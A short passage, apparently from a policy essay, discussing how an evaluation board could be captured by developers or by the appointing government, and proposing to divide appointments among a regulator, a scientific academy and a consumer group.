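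Developers might then lobby for board members who sympathise with them or offer members jobs later, and a government that appointed the board might prefer evaluators who wouldn't embarrass it. Waiting periods and public disclosure would help limit developers' influence but do little about the government's. It would be safer to divide the appointments among several bodies, such as a regulator, a scientific academy and a consumer group, and to let each send its own team with its own questions. This would require still more evaluators and might produce conflicting reports, but if one body chose badly or came under pressure, the others could still investigate.
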